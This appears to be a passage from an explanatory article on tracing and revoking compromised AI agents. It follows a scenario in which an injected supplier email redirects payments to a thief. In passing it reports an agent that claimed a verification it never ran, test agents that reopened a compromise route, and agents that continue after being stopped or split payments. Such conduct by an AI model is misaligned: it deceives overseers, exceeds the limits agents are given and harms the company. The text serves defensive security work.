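int-001   interaction   Ana -> orchestrator: "pay this week's invoices"
del-002   delegation    orchestrator -> payments agent: payments:approve     parent int-001
act-003   action        payments agent -> payment system: approve_payment    parent del-002
auth-004  transition    payments agent: payments:approve -> none             parent act-003
```

The team can start at act-003 and follow the parents back to Ana's request. It can also work out what the payments agent was allowed to do at any moment, such as 09:15, by reading the transition records in order.

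Each party writes its own records, so the payment system logs the request it received, whatever the agent's log contains. Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that the agent is untrustworthy because its behaviour is under investigation. That seems wise, since one agent in Microsoft Research's test reported a verification that left no trace in the logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz would also register records of important actions in a transparency log, an append-only list that issues a receipt, so that nobody can later deny that they existed. None of this helps if a service never recorded the request, or if all the parties that keep the records collude.

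The field names in the draft are placeholders. Its sample action record contains the service and the operation but none of the values sent, so a company that copied it would log "approve payment" without the amount or the account number. Logging everything creates a privacy risk, because prompts and results often contain private data. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest storing the output of tool calls as a hash and keeping the content elsewhere.

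### Where the trail breaks

If Ana's four agents all use an account called finance-bot, the delegation record would show finance-bot giving authority to finance-bot, and the team would have to guess from the timestamps which agent did what. Shared accounts also make revocation clumsy, because disabling finance-bot stops every agent that uses it, including those in departments the thief never reached.

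The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey funded by Strata Identity, which sells identity software. Of the respondents, 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all their environments, and another 46% could do so only in some. The combined 74% is close to the 69% in the survey that Aembit funded.

The trail can also break when every identity is correct. Suppose the mail agent reads 40 messages and writes to the orchestrator, "One supplier has changed banks and its record needs updating." The report carries the trace identifier, but all 40 messages share that identifier, so it doesn't show which one led to the report. The team could still find the thief's invoice by searching for the account number, which the agents passed on unchanged. If an agent had reworded an instruction, though, the team might have no exact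 text to search for.

Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim in a summary to its evidence and recording which decisions that evidence may influence. The sentence about the supplier record would then link to an external email that has no authority over such records.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Agent-BOM, a system that builds a graph of an agent's inputs, goals, reasoning and actions, together with the tools and stored memory it used. An investigator picks a suspicious point, traces backward to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks the permissions and confirmations along the path. The researchers staged four attacks on the OpenClaw agent program, including one in which text saved in one session caused harm in another, and report that they reconstructed all four with the graph. They knew what they were looking for, which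 a real investigator often doesn't. The graph also includes the model's written reasoning, which may not be the real cause of an action.

### Expiry and active revocation

Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to revocation. Waiting for a copied token to expire is reasonable if it lasts five minutes, but at 09:18 the orchestrator's token still has 42 minutes left. If a thief had copied it and could exchange it for payment tokens, two payments a minute at Ana's limit would total 840,000 euros before it expired. Waiting also fails if the payments agent can keep requesting new tokens, so the authorisation server has to stop issuing them in any case.

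When the team revokes a token, the authorisation server marks it as invalid. Whether this stops the next payment depends on how the payment system checks tokens. Many tokens are self-contained. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that a service that receives such a token issued by Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, checks the signature, expiry time and permissions itself, without contacting Entra ID again. A payment system that worked this way would accept a revoked token until it expired.

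The payment system can instead ask the authorisation server whether a token is still active, using the method specified in *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015). Services often cache the answer to avoid asking on every request. If the payment system asked at 09:17 and caches the answer for ten minutes, it will accept the payments agent's token until 09:27, nine minutes after the team revoked it.

### Warnings between services

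The Shared Signals Framework lets the authorisation server, or any other system that notices a problem, send a warning without waiting for a service to ask. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved it as a final specification in September 2025, along with one standard for changes to login sessions, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), and another for changes to accounts. In Ana's company, it would work like this:

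1. The mailbox, the supplier records and the payment system subscribe to warnings from the company's identity provider.
2. At 09:18 the team ends the payments agent's session, and the identity provider sends each subscriber a "session revoked" event.
3. The event identifies the agent. It can also give the time, the reason and whether a person or a policy caused the change.
4. The payment system ends the session, deletes its stored tokens and decisions, and refuses the agent's next request.

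The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID CAEP 1.0* refers to "human or robotic users", so it was not meant only for people. It is easy to complete only part of the fourth step. If the payment system deletes the token but keeps its earlier decision that the payments agent may pay a certain supplier, the agent may still be able to pay that supplier with a different token. Kasselman and colleagues therefore prohibit using stored tokens or decisions that a warning has made invalid.

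Warnings also take time to arrive. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, which describes a system based on CAEP, gives near real time as the goal but says delays can reach 15 minutes. In Ana's case, the payments agent could then continue until 09:33. Because Microsoft relies on warnings to end access, it also lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). This is reasonable if every service acts on the warnings, but a service that misses one could accept a stolen token for more than a day.

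If each agent has its own identity, the team can respond faster by adding a rule at the payment system that refuses all requests from the payments agent. The rule takes effect without any message from another service.

### Withdrawing one delegation among several

Suppose the payments agent also works for the purchasing department, and passes the details of each transfer to a bank agent:

```
company -> invoice orchestrator    -> payments agent -> bank agent
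company -> purchasing orchestrator -> payments agent
```

The team withdraws the delegation from the invoice orchestrator to the payments agent. Software that treats delegations as a tree would revoke everything below that point, and the purchasing department could no longer pay anyone. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) argue in *VERA* that an agent should lose its authority only if every path to it used the withdrawn delegation:

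```
revoked(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

e         the withdrawn delegation
G         all current delegations
reach(G)  the agents that an unbroken path connects to a trusted starting point
A \ B     everything in A that is not in B
```

A path through purchasing still leads to both agents, so both keep their authority. Software can also revoke too little. If the payments agent had passed work to an agent at another company, software that could revoke authority only within Ana's company would miss that agent.

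When a team withdraws several delegations at once, the software must remove them all before checking which agents are cut off. If the team withdraws both delegations to the payments agent and the software checks each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other path remains, so it revokes nothing. In 39,991 tests on randomly generated networks, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent that had been cut off in about 21% of cases.

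Liu, Yu and Jiang tested VERA on 25 workflow setups built with LangGraph, an agent framework, and ran each 20 times. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another path, VERA always preserved its access and the tree method always removed it. Over 1,960 withdrawals, the tree method gave the correct answer in 35.7% of cases and the method restricted to one organisation in 49.0%. VERA was correct in all of them, but the researchers define the correct answer as the one VERA calculates, so its perfect score mainly shows that the software works as designed.

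Rechecking the full set of delegations also gave the correct answer every time, but VERA lets a service check a signed proof without holding the full set. Checking the proof took about 0.46 seconds for a network of 2,000 agents, and the service does it once for each revocation rather than on every call. The workloads were artificial, and VERA doesn't deliver revocations to services, so the delays described above remain.

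The rule also leaves slightly too much authority in place after a compromise. The payments agent keeps the authority it got from purchasing, and could use it to finish Ana's task unless the payment system checks which delegation each request relies on. If the thief had stolen the payments agent's key or altered its code, the team should revoke the agent completely, however many departments depend on it. Liu, Yu and Jiang agree that revoking a whole agent can be appropriate when its key has been compromised.

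### What revocation cannot undo

The effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed, as Zhou and Zhang point out. At 09:18, Ana's company has operations at several stages:

| Operation | Effect of revocation | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that the agent hasn't sent | Stops them | Pay the genuine ones another way |
| The thief's 9,800 euros, already submitted | None | Ask the bank to stop or recall the payment |
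| The 6,000 euros with no reply | Blocks another attempt but doesn't settle the first | Ask the bank whether the payment went through |
| Invoices that the mail agent has read | Stops further reading | Find copies in notes and summaries |
| Any data that an agent has sent outside | None | Warn the people affected and change exposed passwords |

The 6,000-euro payment is on this list because stopping the orchestrator at 09:14 did not stop the payments agent, which had its own token and instructions. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can continue after its parent changes plan. The delegation records show which agents the orchestrator had started, so the team can stop them all together. Revoking their tokens is not enough, because an agent can still write to its own notes or send some messages without one.

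### Safe retries and agents that rephrase them

The company still owes 6,000 euros to the genuine supplier, unless the payment at 09:15 went through. A retry is safe only if it carries the same identifier, often called an idempotency key, as the first attempt:

```
First attempt       pay 6,000 EUR   key 7f3a   no reply
Ordinary retry      pay 6,000 EUR   key 7f3a   the bank recognises the key and pays at most once

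Agent's new plan    pay 3,000 EUR   key b810   the bank pays
                    pay 3,000 EUR   key c52e   the bank pays
```

According to Zhou and Zhang, established methods for recovering failed transactions assume that a program repeats the same request and that a later action can reverse an error. An agent may change its request when it retries. If it splits a 6,000-euro invoice payment into smaller payments after a first attempt that had in fact succeeded, the supplier receives 12,000 euros. Some errors, such as the disclosure of a confidential file, also cannot be reversed.

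The company can reduce this risk by having the payment system, rather than the model, derive the key from the supplier and the invoice number. Both halves of the split payment then get the same key as the first attempt, and the bank pays neither. The invoice number has to come from a stored record, because a model that wrote "2291-B" instead of "2291" would produce a new key. Deriving keys this way would also block a supplier's legitimate instalments until a person released them.

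Even with the correct key, the bank may refuse a duplicate without reporting what happened to the original. Somebody has to query the bank or find the payment on a statement, and the company should keep the 6,000 euros reserved until the outcome is known. Zhou and Zhang would also record which version of Ana's grant authorised the request, so that a reviewer can tell whether that version was still in force at 09:15.

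### Finding and repairing what the invoice changed

By the afternoon all the agents have stopped, but the thief's account number is still in the supplier record and the false note is still in the records agent's files. The email is also still in the mailbox, where the mail agent would read it again on the next run. The team removes the email and then searches forward from it:

```
suspect = {the thief's email}
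repeat until nothing new turns up:
    add every session that read something in suspect
    add everything that those sessions wrote or sent
```

For Ana's run, the search finds the supplier record, the note, the week's payments and the summary the orchestrator sent her. If the records agent loaded the note at 09:10 while searching for duplicate suppliers, every entry it merged afterwards goes on the list too. Much of the list will be harmless, because an agent can read a file without acting on it. The search will miss anything an agent wrote somewhere that isn't logged, such as a shared folder.

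The team can then compare each item with a copy from before 09:00. Standing instructions should be identical, so any difference deserves attention. Supplier records are harder to check because some of the morning's changes were genuine, so someone has to compare the changes with the original documents. The team should finish this before it issues new credentials, because an agent that still loads the false note would act on it again.

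Cleaning one agent at a time works if the altered text is only in that agent's files. If several agents load the same notes or malicious skill, a cleaned agent picks the text up again at its next start. Agents that message one another can also reinfect a cleaned one. In these cases the company has to rebuild the whole group. It should also rebuild the group if it can't tell which agents read the text because of gaps in the log, or if the attacker reached the component that issues credentials, because the attacker could then have created identities that look genuine.

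To rebuild a group of agents, the team stops all of them before cleaning any. It reinstalls their programs and skills from verified copies, restores or empties their memory, replaces their keys, and then reconnects them. It also has to close the route through which the compromise happened, or the restarted agents may reopen it, as OpenAI's test agents did with their message board.

### Knowing which agents exist and who owns them

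A company can stop a whole group of agents only if it knows which agents are in the group. In the Strata survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also summarises, 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents. Another 32% had records that were not real-time, 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. The registries were often scattered. 60% of respondents used a custom or standalone database and 42% used an identity provider, so an investigator may need to combine several lists.

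A second survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, paid for by Token Security, another identity company, suggests that even organisations that keep lists of their agents are missing some. According to Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure*, 82% of organisations had unknown agents running, although 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. The two surveys have similar findings, but the same association ran both, and both sponsors sell products for the problem the surveys describe.

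Ownership is no clearer. Aembit reports that only 9% of respondents in its survey gave their identity team responsibility for agents' access. Its summary, that almost no one owns agent identity, goes too far because another team may be responsible. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes ownership in the same survey as fragmented. Fragmented ownership is still a problem at 09:12 if Ana doesn't know who is allowed to switch off the payments agent.

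The Token Security survey uses the term "retirement debt" for agents that keep their permissions after people have stopped using them. If Ana's company tested an earlier payments agent in the spring and never deleted its credentials, that agent could still approve payments after the team revoked the current agent's credentials.
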